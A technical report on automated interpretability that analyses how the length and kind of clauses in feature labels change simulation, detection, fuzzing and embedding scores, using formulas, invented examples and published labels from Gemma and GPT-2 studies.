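# How the length and detail of feature labels affect automated interpretability scores

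## How feature labels are written and scored

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to describe, in plain language, what the parts of another neural network respond to. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers to predict the next token. A neuron is one of the units that produce these numbers, and the number it produces is called its activation. A neuron is active, or fires, where its activation is well above zero. If a neuron fires on the names of rivers and hardly anywhere else, "names of rivers" is a fair description of it, and researchers have learned a little about what the network computes.

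Most neurons are polysemantic, which means that they fire on several unrelated patterns. A common remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network trained on the activations at one point in the model. Its encoder turns the list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original list from the few nonzero entries. Training brings the rebuilt list closer to the original. The entries of the long list are the SAE's features, and they tend to be easier to describe than neurons. The procedure below works for both, so "feature" can mean either.

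There are too many features for people to describe by hand. The SAEs studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) include ones with about 131,000 features for each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, or some 5.5 million features in total. A person who spent five minutes on each would need more than two hundred working years to describe them all. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote and scored a short description for every one of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Papers call such a description an explanation, an interpretation or a label; this report uses "label".

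### One run of the pipeline

This section follows the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues because they released it as a software library, delphi, that other groups build on. The software runs 10 million tokens of web text through the model and records where each feature fires. Features that never fire on that sample, about 15% in the larger Gemma SAEs, can't be labeled because there are no examples to describe.

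For each remaining feature, the software picks 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature is active. It puts double angle brackets around the active tokens and lists their activations after each passage. A language model, the explainer, receives these passages and is told to describe what the marked text has in common. One example in the prompt shows three passages with the marked phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", followed by the label "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." The explainer passes on only a phrase or sentence like this one.

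The scorer is also a language model, often the same one that wrote the label but with a fresh prompt. It receives the label and a set of test passages, and uses the label to predict where the feature is active, without access to the 40 passages or to any activations. In the main comparisons of Paulo and colleagues, the test set held 100 passages that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 100 that do not. A program compares the predictions with the recorded activations and computes the score.

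The test passages should be different from those the explainer was given, because otherwise a label that fits only the explainer's passages would score too well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a strict version of this, with separate sets of articles for writing and testing labels. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that the current version of delphi, a common software package, is less strict. It draws both sets with the same random seed, so 10 of every feature's 50 test examples had also gone to the explainer.

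The choice of passages that do not activate the feature also matters. Most pipelines draw them at random, and random passages seldom resemble activating ones. A few add close negatives, which resemble the activating passages but do not activate the feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* finds these by looking for passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder entry is active.

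### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the oldest of the three common tests in the paper behind OpenAI's project. The scorer receives the label and a passage split into tokens, with every activation replaced by the word "unknown", and predicts each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. Instead of using a written answer, the software can take the average of the numbers on the scale, weighted by the probability the scorer assigns to each. For example, if the scorer puts 70% on 0 and 30% on 10, its prediction is 3.

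The test passages are usually a mixture of the feature's strongest ones and random ones. The software strings all their tokens into a single list and computes the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_i$ and the predicted activations $p_i$, where $\bar a$ and $\bar p$ are the averages over the whole list:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}}$$

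The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means that the predictions have no linear relation to the truth. If a four-token passage has true activations 0, 0, 8, 0, a scorer that predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 gets a score of exactly 1, because multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the correlation. A scorer that predicts 0, 5, 5, 0 gets only 0.58, because it also predicts activation on the second token, where the true activation is 0.

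In practice, most scores are low. OpenAI found just over 1,000 GPT-2 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, which means the label accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activity, according to GPT-4's predictions. Chen found an average score of 0.16 in a sample of 400 neurons from the same set of GPT-2 neurons.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because it requires a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimate that even its less demanding variant takes about five times as much compute as the two tests they proposed as replacements. Both tests treat a label as a classifier, a rule that sorts text by whether the feature is active.

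In detection, the scorer receives the label and five passages in shuffled order, with no tokens marked. It outputs 1 for each passage in which it predicts the feature is active anywhere, and 0 for the others. It does not have to identify which token activates the feature.

In fuzzing, the scorer again gets the label and five passages, but some tokens in each passage are now in brackets, and it answers 1 for a passage only if every bracketed token fits the label. One demonstration in the prompt has a label about positions in American football. A passage with "tight end" in brackets gets a 1, and a passage about line coaches with "about" and "men" in brackets gets a 0.

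The number that usually comes out of either test is balanced accuracy. Call the cases where the right answer is 1 positives and the rest negatives. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the hit rate on the positives and the correct-rejection rate on the negatives:

$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{positives answered 1}}{\text{all positives}} + \frac{\text{negatives answered 0}}{\text{all negatives}}\right)$$

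EleutherAI, the research group that built the pipeline, had a practical reason to use balanced accuracy. The detection test in its first write-up, from July 2024, used 50 activating passages and only 20 others. A scorer that marked every passage as activating would be right on 71% of them, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing. A scorer that accepts 40 of the 50 and rejects 15 of the 20 has a hit rate of 0.8 and a correct-rejection rate of 0.75, so its balanced accuracy is the average, 0.775. Balanced accuracy equals plain accuracy when a test has as many negatives as positives. For the features that Paulo and colleagues used to compare pipeline settings, the median label scored 0.76 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection.

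Fuzzing has been run with at least two kinds of negative examples. In EleutherAI's first version, the negatives were activating passages with the wrong tokens marked, so a scorer could not identify them from the passage's general topic. In the fuzzing runs that Chen examined on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels, the negatives are passages where the feature never activates, with arbitrary tokens marked. A scorer can partly succeed on these by using topic alone, which makes the test more like detection.

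The three tests only partly agree. Paulo and colleagues ran all of them on the same 800 labels and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. Fuzzing agreed fairly well with simulation (0.75) and with detection (0.73). Detection and simulation agreed much less (0.44), which makes sense because detection tests predictions about whole passages and simulation tests predictions about single tokens. A change to a label can therefore raise one score without changing another.

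Scores with the same name can also be computed differently. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports detection and fuzzing as the area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative. Guessing gives 0.5 on this scale too, but the two scales do not otherwise match. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the name "simulation score" for a measure with no token-level predictions. The scorer guesses how strongly each whole document activates the feature, on a short scale of bins, and the score is the Spearman correlation between guessed and true bins. A 0.7 in one paper and a 0.6 in another are therefore very weak evidence that the first paper's labels are better. It is much safer to compare two labels for the same feature, using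 the same scorer and the same test passages.

### What "longer" can mean

None of these formulas includes the label's length, so extra words can change a score only by changing the scorer's predictions. Whether they do depends on the kind of words added. For example, a feature that fires on the names of weekdays wherever they occur could have the short label "names of weekdays". Here are four ways to make that label longer.

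| What the added words do | Longer label | Cases the label covers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same claim | "words that serve as names for the seven days that make up a week" | The same |
| Narrow it (narrowing clause) | "names of weekdays, in announcements of meetings" | Fewer |
| Extend it (alternative clause) | "names of weekdays or names of months" | More |
| Add examples or exceptions | "names of weekdays, such as Monday or Friday, but not short forms like Mon" | Nearly the same, with the edges spelled out |

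The narrowing clause and the alternative clause add about the same number of words but have opposite effects on the scorer's predictions. Both are false for this feature, but if a feature fired only in announcements of meetings, the narrowing clause would be true and the short label would be faulty. Word count therefore doesn't show whether a label has improved, and the effect of each kind of clause on each score has to be worked out from the formulas.

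The last row is a looser category than the others. An example doesn't always change what a label claims, but it can clarify an ambiguous label for the scorer. An exception is, strictly speaking, a short clause that narrows the claim.

Labels from real pipelines mix these types. One label printed by Paulo and colleagues begins "Adjectives describing a person's expertise or proficiency", adds that such adjectives often convey capability, and ends with four examples. The opening mostly determines which passages fit the label. The clause about capability nearly repeats the opening, but the word "often" makes it hard to classify. Something that is only often true neither clearly excludes a passage nor clearly admits one, so its effect depends on how much weight the scorer gives it.

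There are reasons to expect longer labels to score higher and reasons to expect them not to, and the answer may depend on the test and the kind of words added. OpenAI warned that its project had looked only for short labels, while some neurons may behave in ways that can't be described briefly. Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, believe shorter labels are generally more useful. They note that current scores ignore length, and they plan to account for it in later metrics.

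A controlled experiment on label length would keep the feature, scorer and test passages the same and change only the number of words. Few researchers have run one. Length usually changes because the explainer, the prompt or the selection of passages has changed, and the label's content changes too. For example, Paulo and colleagues give two labels for a feature that fires on "buffer" and related words. The first, written from the passages that activate the feature most strongly, describes things that separate or protect. The second, written from passages across the whole range of activation, adds "buff" and the television character Buffy. The second label covers more cases but is three words shorter, at 29 words against 32. Any difference between their scores would come almost entirely from their content rather than their length.

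## What the scoring formulas predict when words are added

A label divides text into cases it covers and cases it doesn't. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reads this strictly, as a claim that a neuron fires on "all and only" the text that fits the label. Such a claim can be wrong in two ways. The feature may fire on text outside the label, or the label may cover text on which the feature stays inactive. Recall measures the first problem and precision the second:

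$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

True positives (TP) are cases that fit the label and activate the feature. False negatives (FN) activate the feature but don't fit the label, and false positives (FP) fit the label but don't activate the feature. Balanced accuracy includes recall, as its hit rate, but not precision, and most of the predictions below follow from that omission.

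*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example from an image model. A neuron fires on pets, and the test set contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.67, because it leaves out the cat. The label "animal" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5. Of the three labels, only "pet" scores 1 on both measures.

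A narrowing clause can remove false positives but can also lose true cases, so recall falls or stays the same. Precision usually rises, but it falls if the clause removes mostly true cases. An alternative clause raises recall or leaves it unchanged, but it may add false positives. Which kind a label needs depends on the feature. Oikarinen and colleagues treat a polysemantic neuron as an "or" of several concepts, so a label that names only one of them is too specific and needs an alternative clause. If a neuron fires only on flying birds, the label "bird" is too generic and needs a narrowing clause.

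### When a clause raises balanced accuracy

Suppose that a narrowing clause leads the scorer to reject a further fraction $n$ of the negatives, which is right, and a further fraction $m$ of the positives, which is wrong. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates, so it changes by

$$\Delta \text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}(n - m)$$

If an alternative clause brings in a fraction $m$ of the positives and a fraction $n$ of the negatives, the sign flips and the change is $\tfrac{1}{2}(m-n)$. A clause that repeats the label has $m = n = 0$, so it does not change the score.

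When the scorer answers only yes or no, the AUC equals balanced accuracy, so it follows the same rule. Both $m$ and $n$ depend on the feature and the clause, but $n$ also depends on which negatives the tester picked. That choice can decide whether a more accurate label scores higher or lower.

### The "don't stop" feature

One of the neurons in OpenAI's labeling project fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". OpenAI credits Leo Gao with finding it and with first noticing that the project's labels were too broad. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) warn that a label covering every "stop" gets a high score for this neuron, although the neuron doesn't fire on most uses of the word. They attribute this to a score that depends too much on recall, and they expect the problem to get worse as sparse autoencoders grow and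 their features become sparser and more specific.

The same thing happens in detection. Suppose 1 in 1,000 random negatives contains the word "stop". With the broad label "the word 'stop'", the scorer accepts every positive and rejects 99.9% of the negatives, so balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.999)/2 = 0.9995. The narrower label "'stop', after a negated verb" removes the false positives, but suppose the scorer also misses a tenth of the true cases, perhaps because the writer left out the apostrophe. Balanced accuracy is then (0.9 + 1)/2 = 0.95. The narrower label describes the neuron much better but scores lower. With these negatives, adding the clause raises the score only if it makes the scorer miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the true cases.

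Real tests are usually too small to show the broad label's tiny loss. With 100 random negatives, as in the main comparisons of Paulo and colleagues, about 90% of test sets would contain no "stop", so the broad label would get a perfect 1 on them. With the 10 random negative sentences that van der Ben and colleagues use for each feature, this would happen about 99% of the time.

The two labels differ greatly in precision. If the feature is active in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary passages, then 10 passages in 100,000 activate it. The broad label also matches about 100 others that contain "stop" without the negation, so its precision is 10/110, or 9%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.17 for the broad label and 0.95 for the narrow one.

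Gao and colleagues found measuring precision extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the scorer, so they turned to a cheaper method, Neuron to Graph. Its labels are collections of short token patterns with wildcards, which a program can check without a language model. An extra pattern in such a label is an alternative clause, and an extra required token inside a pattern is a narrowing one. One of their pattern labels has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. Narrowing it further could remove almost no false positives, while adding patterns might recover the 44% of cases it misses.

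### How general the bias is

Oikarinen and colleagues show that the bias towards broad labels follows from the scoring formula and is not specific to the "don't stop" neuron. They start with a correct label and make it less accurate in two ways. One test randomly deletes half of the cases that fit the label, which imitates adding a false narrowing clause. The other adds random cases until the label covers twice as many, which imitates adding a false alternative clause. A sound score should fall in both tests.

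For a feature that fires on a fraction $\gamma$ of all inputs and has a perfect label, halving the coverage lowers balanced accuracy by 0.25, however rare the feature is. Doubling the coverage lowers it by

$$\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

because the added cases make up only $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the negatives. For a feature that fires on 1 input in 1,000, the loss is 0.0005. In a test with 100 negatives, a single wrong answer on a negative changes the score by 0.005, ten times as much.

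Their experiments on real neurons, in vision and language models, agree with the formula. They counted a score as falling only if it dropped by more than 0.001. Balanced accuracy fell for 99% of neurons when they halved the coverage but for only 54% when they doubled it, and AUC fell for 95% and 59% respectively. With a cutoff of 0.0001, balanced accuracy fell for nearly every neuron they tested in the last layer of an image classifier, even when they doubled the coverage. Balanced accuracy therefore does fall when a label is too broad, but often by far less than a practical test can detect.

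Adding random cases only crudely imitates a broader description, so the paper also tested real broader descriptions. For 1,000 neurons that each stand for one image category, it replaced the category with the next broader concept in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from general to specific. Balanced accuracy fell for 65% of the neurons, compared with none when random cases were added. The paper calls the two results essentially identical. Balanced accuracy does fail both tests, since 65% is below the 90% pass mark, but the effects differ greatly in size. This is probably because the next broader concept often covers much more than twice as many images. Balanced accuracy therefore favors broad labels only up to a point. The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad but still rare, so its score barely drops, whereas "verbs" would fit nearly every random passage and score close to 0.5.

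### Close negatives

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of random negatives. Most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so the token a feature fires on seldom appears in a random passage, and the test can't show whether the feature fires on that token everywhere or only in a certain context. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats separating the intended property from its alternatives as the critical question, and points to hard negatives and methods that revise labels using counterexamples.

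Close negatives change the result for the "don't stop" labels completely. Say that half of the negatives contain "stop" without a negation and the other half don't contain the word. The scorer with the broad label now accepts half of the negatives, and balanced accuracy drops to (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The narrow label stays at 0.95. These are the invented scores for three mixtures:

| Label | Random negatives | Half of the negatives close | All negatives close |
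|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'stop'" | 0.9995 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| "'stop', after a negated verb", missing a tenth of true cases | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The same label, missing no true cases | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With random negatives, the narrowing clause could lose only 1 true case in 1,000 before the score fell, whereas with half of the negatives close, it could lose almost half of the true cases and still raise the score. Random negatives also give an explainer little reason to add detail, because even a flawless narrowing clause raises the score by only 0.0005 (last row).

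Some recent tests mix near misses with other negatives. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), each detection test has 10 negatives where the feature's activation is zero and 10 near misses where its peak activation stays below the threshold for counting as active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports separate scores for random and close negatives, with up to 50 of each per feature.

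These passages are close to the feature but not always to the label. If a similar feature fires on "quit" and "halt", its passages may not contain "stop", in which case the broad label already excludes them. A narrowing clause can raise the score only by excluding negatives that fit the rest of the label.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes a stricter score. It compares the feature being tested with the features most similar to it. For each comparison, a judge model sees two passages, one for the tested feature and one for the similar feature. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the tested feature's passage as a better fit to its label. A tie counts as a failure, so a label such as "plural nouns", which may fit both passages equally well, could score near 0. Adding a true clause that narrows the label enough to separate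 the two features would then raise the score substantially.

The same paper offers an easier fix, which is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features in its "collision cluster", the group that shares its description. In one set of published annotations, the score for "plural nouns" would be divided by 101. This formula comes close to rewarding length itself. If clusters are based on wording, any extra words that make a label unique would remove the penalty, even if those words were false. A label shared by 101 features would drop from a detection score of 0.9 to about 0.009, while a unique label with a false clause would keep its score of 0.6.

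### Adding alternatives

In another example with invented numbers, a feature's positives are 70% weekday names and 30% month names. The label "weekday names" has a hit rate of 0.7, and if it fits none of the negatives, its balanced accuracy is (0.7 + 1)/2 = 0.85. Adding "or month names" raises this to 1. If the explainer also adds "or numbers", which is false and fits 40% of the negatives, the score falls to (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.80. The longest of the three labels scores lowest, even though it includes everything that is true of the feature.

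How much a false alternative lowers the score depends on how many negatives it fits. "Or names of Norse gods" might fit 1 negative in 1,000, which would lower a perfect score only to 0.9995. An explainer that lists several rare guesses therefore risks very little under random negatives, and gains a lot if one of them is right. However, ten false alternatives that each independently fit 2% of the negatives would together fit about 18% of them and lower a perfect score to 0.91.

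Passage length also affects detection scores, because the scorer accepts a passage if any token in it matches the label. If 1.6% of tokens are numbers, spread evenly through the text, about 40% of 32-token passages and about 64% of 64-token passages contain a number. Adding the same false "or numbers" to the label would cut a perfect score to 0.80 with the shorter passages and to 0.68 with the longer ones.

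### Simulation

Simulation uses a correlation, which treats the two kinds of error more evenly. The arithmetic is simplest if the scorer's predictions are only yes or no and the feature is either on or off. The Pearson correlation is then

$$r = \frac{N \cdot TP - A \cdot M}{\sqrt{A \cdot M \cdot (N-A) \cdot (N-M)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens, $A$ the number of active ones, $M$ the number that the scorer marks, and $TP$ the number that are both active and marked. Suppose a test has 1,000 tokens, 10 of them active. A broad label leads the scorer to mark all 10 and 10 others. A narrow label leads it to mark 5 of the 10 and nothing else.

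| Error | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy over tokens | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 extra tokens marked | 0.5 | 1 | 0.995 | about 0.70 |
| 5 of the 10 active tokens missed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | about 0.70 |

Balanced accuracy barely registers the first error, and correlation penalizes both equally. Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves the general result. As the number of true negatives (inactive tokens that the scorer leaves unmarked) grows without limit, this correlation approaches

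$$\sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

which is 0.707 in both rows. A narrowing clause should therefore raise a simulation score whenever it multiplies precision by more than it divides recall. On ordinary text, the broad "stop" label with its 9% precision would get a correlation of about 0.30, and the narrow label that misses a tenth of true cases would get about 0.95.

Yet the broad label got a high simulation score in OpenAI's project because the test passages were the usual mixture of strongly activating and random ones. In the strongly activating passages, "stop" tends to come after a negation, and the random passages rarely contain "stop", so a scorer with the broad label makes hardly any mistakes.

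Oikarinen and colleagues measured the effect of this sampling in simulated data, using whole inputs instead of tokens. They put every score on a scale from 0 to 1, so a drop of 0.29 in correlation counts as about 0.15. For a feature that fires on 1 input in 1,000, doubling the label's coverage lowered the score by 0.147 when they sampled inputs evenly, but by only 0.0002 when half of the sample came from the inputs that activated the feature most strongly. Halving the coverage lowered the score by 0.147 with even sampling and by 0.393 with the mixed sample. The mixed sample therefore increases the penalty for missed cases and nearly removes the penalty for excess breadth. They think this also explains why, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons had very high simulation scores but relatively low F1 scores.

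Token-level simulation can still penalize a broad label, because even a strongly activating passage contains many inactive tokens. Suppose the "don't stop" neuron is labeled "phrases about not stopping", and the scorer marks both "don't" and "stop" each time, although the neuron activates only on "stop". With 10 such phrases in 1,000 tokens, the scorer would mark 10 tokens wrongly, and the correlation would be about 0.70. Adding "at the word 'stop'" to the label would raise it to 1. The added words would not change the detection score, because in detection the scorer only has to accept the passage.

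Describing activation strength in a label can also affect simulation scores, but not by much. If a feature fires at 10 on five tokens, at 5 on another five, and not at all on the other 990, correctly predicting only whether it fires on each token already gives a correlation of 0.95. Telling the scorer which five activations are stronger can add at most 0.05. This fits Paulo and colleagues' view that a good guess about whether an SAE feature is active captures most of its variation, because these features are so sparse.

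### Fuzzing

Fuzzing marks the candidate tokens for the scorer, so a label can score well with less detail about where in a passage the feature fires.

Paulo and colleagues discuss a feature whose label describes web addresses with query parameters and their use in requesting particular data or actions from a page. The label scores 0.97 in fuzzing and 0.19 in simulation. In simulation, the scorer has to decide which parts of the address activate the feature, which the label doesn't specify. In fuzzing, the scorer only has to distinguish marked pieces of a link from marked text that is most likely not a link, and the label is enough for that. Adding a clause that names the right part of the address could raise the simulation score a great deal, but could raise the fuzzing score by at most 0.03.

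The result depends on which words are wrongly marked in the negatives. If the negatives are "don't stop" passages with some unrelated word marked, the label "the word 'stop'" already scores perfectly, so mentioning the negation can't raise the score. Adding the clause "at the word 'stop'" helps only if some of the negatives have "don't" marked.

The number of marks also matters, because the scorer should accept a passage only if every marked token fits. Suppose a vague label fits one token in five by chance. With one wrong mark per negative, the scorer wrongly accepts 20% of the negatives. With three wrong marks, it accepts only 0.8% if the tokens are independent, so the vagueness barely lowers the label's score. More marks lower the score of a narrow label. If it fits each truly active token with a probability of 0.9, a positive with nine marks passes only 39% of the time. A real scorer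 is probably more lenient, but both effects favor broad labels.

In the fuzzing runs that Chen examined, positives averaged 1.9 marks for GPT-2 and 9.2 for Gemma, while negatives averaged 3.6 and 19.9. A scorer could also use this difference to tell positives from negatives without the label. Because fuzzing scores depend so much on the marks, it is sensible that *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* compares them only with one another and never with detection scores.

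### What the formulas leave out

This arithmetic assumes that the scorer applies the label exactly as written, but a language model may overlook a clause in a long label or give it less weight than the opening words. In the mixture where half of the negatives are close, the broad "stop" label gets 0.75 and the narrow one gets 0.95. If the scorer applies the narrowing clause only half of the time, the narrow label's score drops to 0.85.

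A scorer can also get the logic of a label wrong. Suppose the label is "the word 'stop' and a negation before it", and the scorer treats "and" as "or". The narrowing clause then works as an alternative clause, and the scorer accepts any passage with a negation. If 30% of random negatives contain one, balanced accuracy falls to 0.85, compared with 0.9995 for the short label. The opposite mistake is also possible, because English often uses "and" for alternatives. "Names of weekdays and months" normally covers both kinds of name, but a scorer that required both in the same passage would reject nearly all of the positives.

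Under random negatives, errors like these can easily lower the score more than the content of the added words raises it. A perfect narrowing clause would raise the broad "stop" label's score by only 0.0005. If the longer wording causes even one extra mistake per hundred positives, the score falls by 0.005.

The effect of hedges such as "often" is harder to predict. Suppose a feature fires on "don't stop" but not on plain "stop", and its label is "the word 'stop', often after a negation". The scorer rates "don't stop" at 0.9, plain "stop" at 0.7 and everything else at 0.1. If any rating above 0.5 counts as a yes and half of the negatives are plain "stop", balanced accuracy is 0.75, the same as without the hedge. The AUC is 1, because it depends only on the order of the ratings and every positive ranks above every negative.

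Extra words can also help without changing the label's intended claim. A feature that fires on the fish called bass could have the label "bass", which a scorer might take to mean the musical instrument. Adding "the fish" doesn't change the intended claim, so the formulas predict no change, but a scorer that had misread the short label would now give different answers.

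## Individual labels that were too vague or too detailed

Published examples of real labels give a first check on this arithmetic. The most useful are labels that score well on one test and badly on another, because the gap points to what the label leaves out. Paulo and colleagues discuss four of them, all for features of Gemma 2 9B:

| What the label describes | Length | Higher score | Lower score |
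|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs that link a subject to more information | 15 words | Fuzzing, 0.90 | Detection, 0.43 |
| Web addresses with query parameters | 18 words | Fuzzing, 0.97 | Simulation, 0.19 |
| Logical operators and conjunctions | 34 words | Simulation, 0.73 | Embedding, 0.43 |
| Words that connect clauses or indicate movement | 21 words | Embedding, 0.74 | Simulation, 0.04 |

These labels were chosen because their scores disagree, so they can't show how common such disagreements are. Each disagreement is explained, but no better wording was tested, so the suggestions below about which words would have helped are inferences.

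### Labels on which the tests disagree

The first label describes verbs that "link a subject to additional information" and adds that the tone is often formal or descriptive. The feature activates mostly in sentences like "This is needed because Magento" and "this is technically correct syntax". When the active tokens are marked, the scorer correctly accepts these passages. Without the marks, it rejects them and accepts passages where the feature is inactive, such as one in which a neuroscientist "calls the research" a tour de force. Paulo and colleagues conclude that the label is specific enough about the tokens but too vague about the context. Nearly every English passage has a verb that links a subject to more information, so the tone is probably the only part of the label that the scorer can use to tell passages apart.

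In both printed examples, "is" comes directly after "this". If that holds for most of the feature's other passages, adding "especially 'is' after 'this'" to the label would have raised the detection score. The addition would have excluded both wrongly accepted passages that Paulo and colleagues print, including one that contains "is" after a different subject. The fuzzing score could have risen by at most 0.1.

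The label about web addresses, discussed earlier, has the opposite fault, because it doesn't specify which part of the address activates the feature. The last 12 of its 18 words only explain what query parameters are for. Replacing them with the name of the right part would probably raise the simulation score and shorten the label.

The other two cases involve embedding scores, which come from a test that takes less compute. A small model turns the label and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a program ranks the passages by their similarity to the label. The score is the AUC of that ranking. The test doesn't check whether each passage fits the label, so a label can score well just by being about the same subject as the activating passages.

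The 34-word label begins with "logical operators and conjunctions" and later includes "simple addition" and "contrasting or additional information". In all three printed passages the feature fires on the word "plus", which isn't in the label. The scorer still finds "plus" in simulation. In "the cost of the unit itself, plus installation and construction costs", it marks "plus" but not "and", although "and" is also a conjunction. Perhaps the word "addition" in the label led the scorer to mark "plus". The embedding score is low because passages about building costs, potato bread and comic books don't resemble a description of logical operators.

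Adding "especially the word 'plus'" would probably raise the simulation score, since the label would then specify which conjunctions count. It might not raise the embedding score much, because the passages would still be about bread and comics. If the feature fires on nothing else, the three-word label "the word 'plus'" might score higher than the original on both tests.

The label about movement fails in simulation for a different reason. It covers verbs, prepositions and adverbs with several possible functions, so it fits far too many tokens. In one passage, the feature fires within "to close down", but the scorer misses this and marks "waited" and "to" in "waited for Mr. Smith to speak". The embedding score is high because most of the activating sentences mention motion. Adding a clause that narrows the label to the right words would raise the simulation score, and probably the fuzzing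 score, but would barely change the embedding score.

### Eight labels chosen without regard to score

Paulo and colleagues also print eight labels for features drawn at random from those strongly active on four tokens they picked from one sentence. The two shortest labels, with 9 and 11 words, average 0.93 in detection and 0.85 in fuzzing. The other six have 17 to 29 words and average 0.75 and 0.67.

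The longest label starts with proper and common nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts" and ends with "varied applications and contexts". Most of its words rule out almost nothing, and it scores 0.68 in detection and 0.56 in fuzzing. Length alone doesn't explain these low scores, because the 22-word label about adjectives for a person's expertise, which ends with four examples, scores 0.88 in detection and 0.83 in fuzzing.

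Each of the eight labels describes a different feature, so the difficulty of the features could explain the whole difference in scores. When a feature has a clean pattern, the explainer can describe it in a few words and the scorer can easily apply the description. When the explainer finds no clear pattern, it may produce a long list of details. In that case the long label and the low score have the same cause, and shortening the label wouldn't raise the score.

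### An audit of 50 labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne, who worked on automated labeling in a mentoring program for AI safety research, describe a broader check in a post on the forum LessWrong. They examined the labels that delphi produced for the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer. A label had to account for most of the feature's activations, hold up on edge cases, have clear boundaries, mention any clear effect on the model's output, and take no more than one or two brief sentences. Of the 50 labels, 19 failed:

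| Fault | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A label with exhaustive lists of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Describes the input, although the feature seems to be about the model's output | 7 | A feature that anticipates words related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for tokens that end in "u" |
| Technically correct but unclear or too wordy | 3 | An 89-word list of day-of-week markers and time ranges |

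The first group includes both labels that need a narrowing clause and labels that need an alternative clause, so the count doesn't support either longer or shorter labels. Adding "that end in 'u'" would have fixed one of the two wrong labels, "short substrings". The other described a feature as responding to the preposition "on", when it actually responds to nouns related to television. Adding "or nouns related to television" would let the scorer find the true cases, but "on" would still fit many passages where the feature is inactive, so the label needs to be replaced.

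For the 89-word label, Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest "temporal information in formal event announcements". They count 14 words in their version, but this phrase has six. It is much easier to read, but it also has a different meaning. "Temporal information" covers years and months as well as weekdays and time ranges, while "formal event announcements" restricts the context. The phrase could therefore score higher or lower than the long label. Since brevity was one of the criteria, the audit shows that the long label was impractical for people, not that a scorer would have trouble with it.

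### Careful labels with low scores

Parkhamchuk and Payne then compared scores on 27 features. Interpretability researchers wrote one set of labels after testing their own prompts and artificially strengthening the features to see how the model's output changed. Delphi wrote another set, and an AI agent with similar tools to the researchers' wrote a third. These are the average scores:

| Who wrote the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
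|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| AI agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The researchers' labels had the best overall score on only one feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider these labels better by their own criteria, and they think the qualifications in them caused the scorer to make errors. More than 98% of a feature's activations are weaker and much noisier than the clean-looking top examples. A label that covers these weaker activations needs extra conditions, which make it harder to apply.

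One pair of labels supports this explanation well. Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% in detection. The researchers' label scored 59%. It was a full sentence stating that the feature "activates on" the words "so" and "thus" in the phrases "so far" and "thus far", and the word "to" in "to date". Every passage that fits the short label also fits the long one, so a scorer that applied both literally would find at least as many true cases with the long one. "Thus far" and "to date" are also too rare in ordinary text to cause many false positives. The 38.5-point difference therefore probably comes from the scorer misreading the long label, perhaps by treating "so" or "to" alone as a match.

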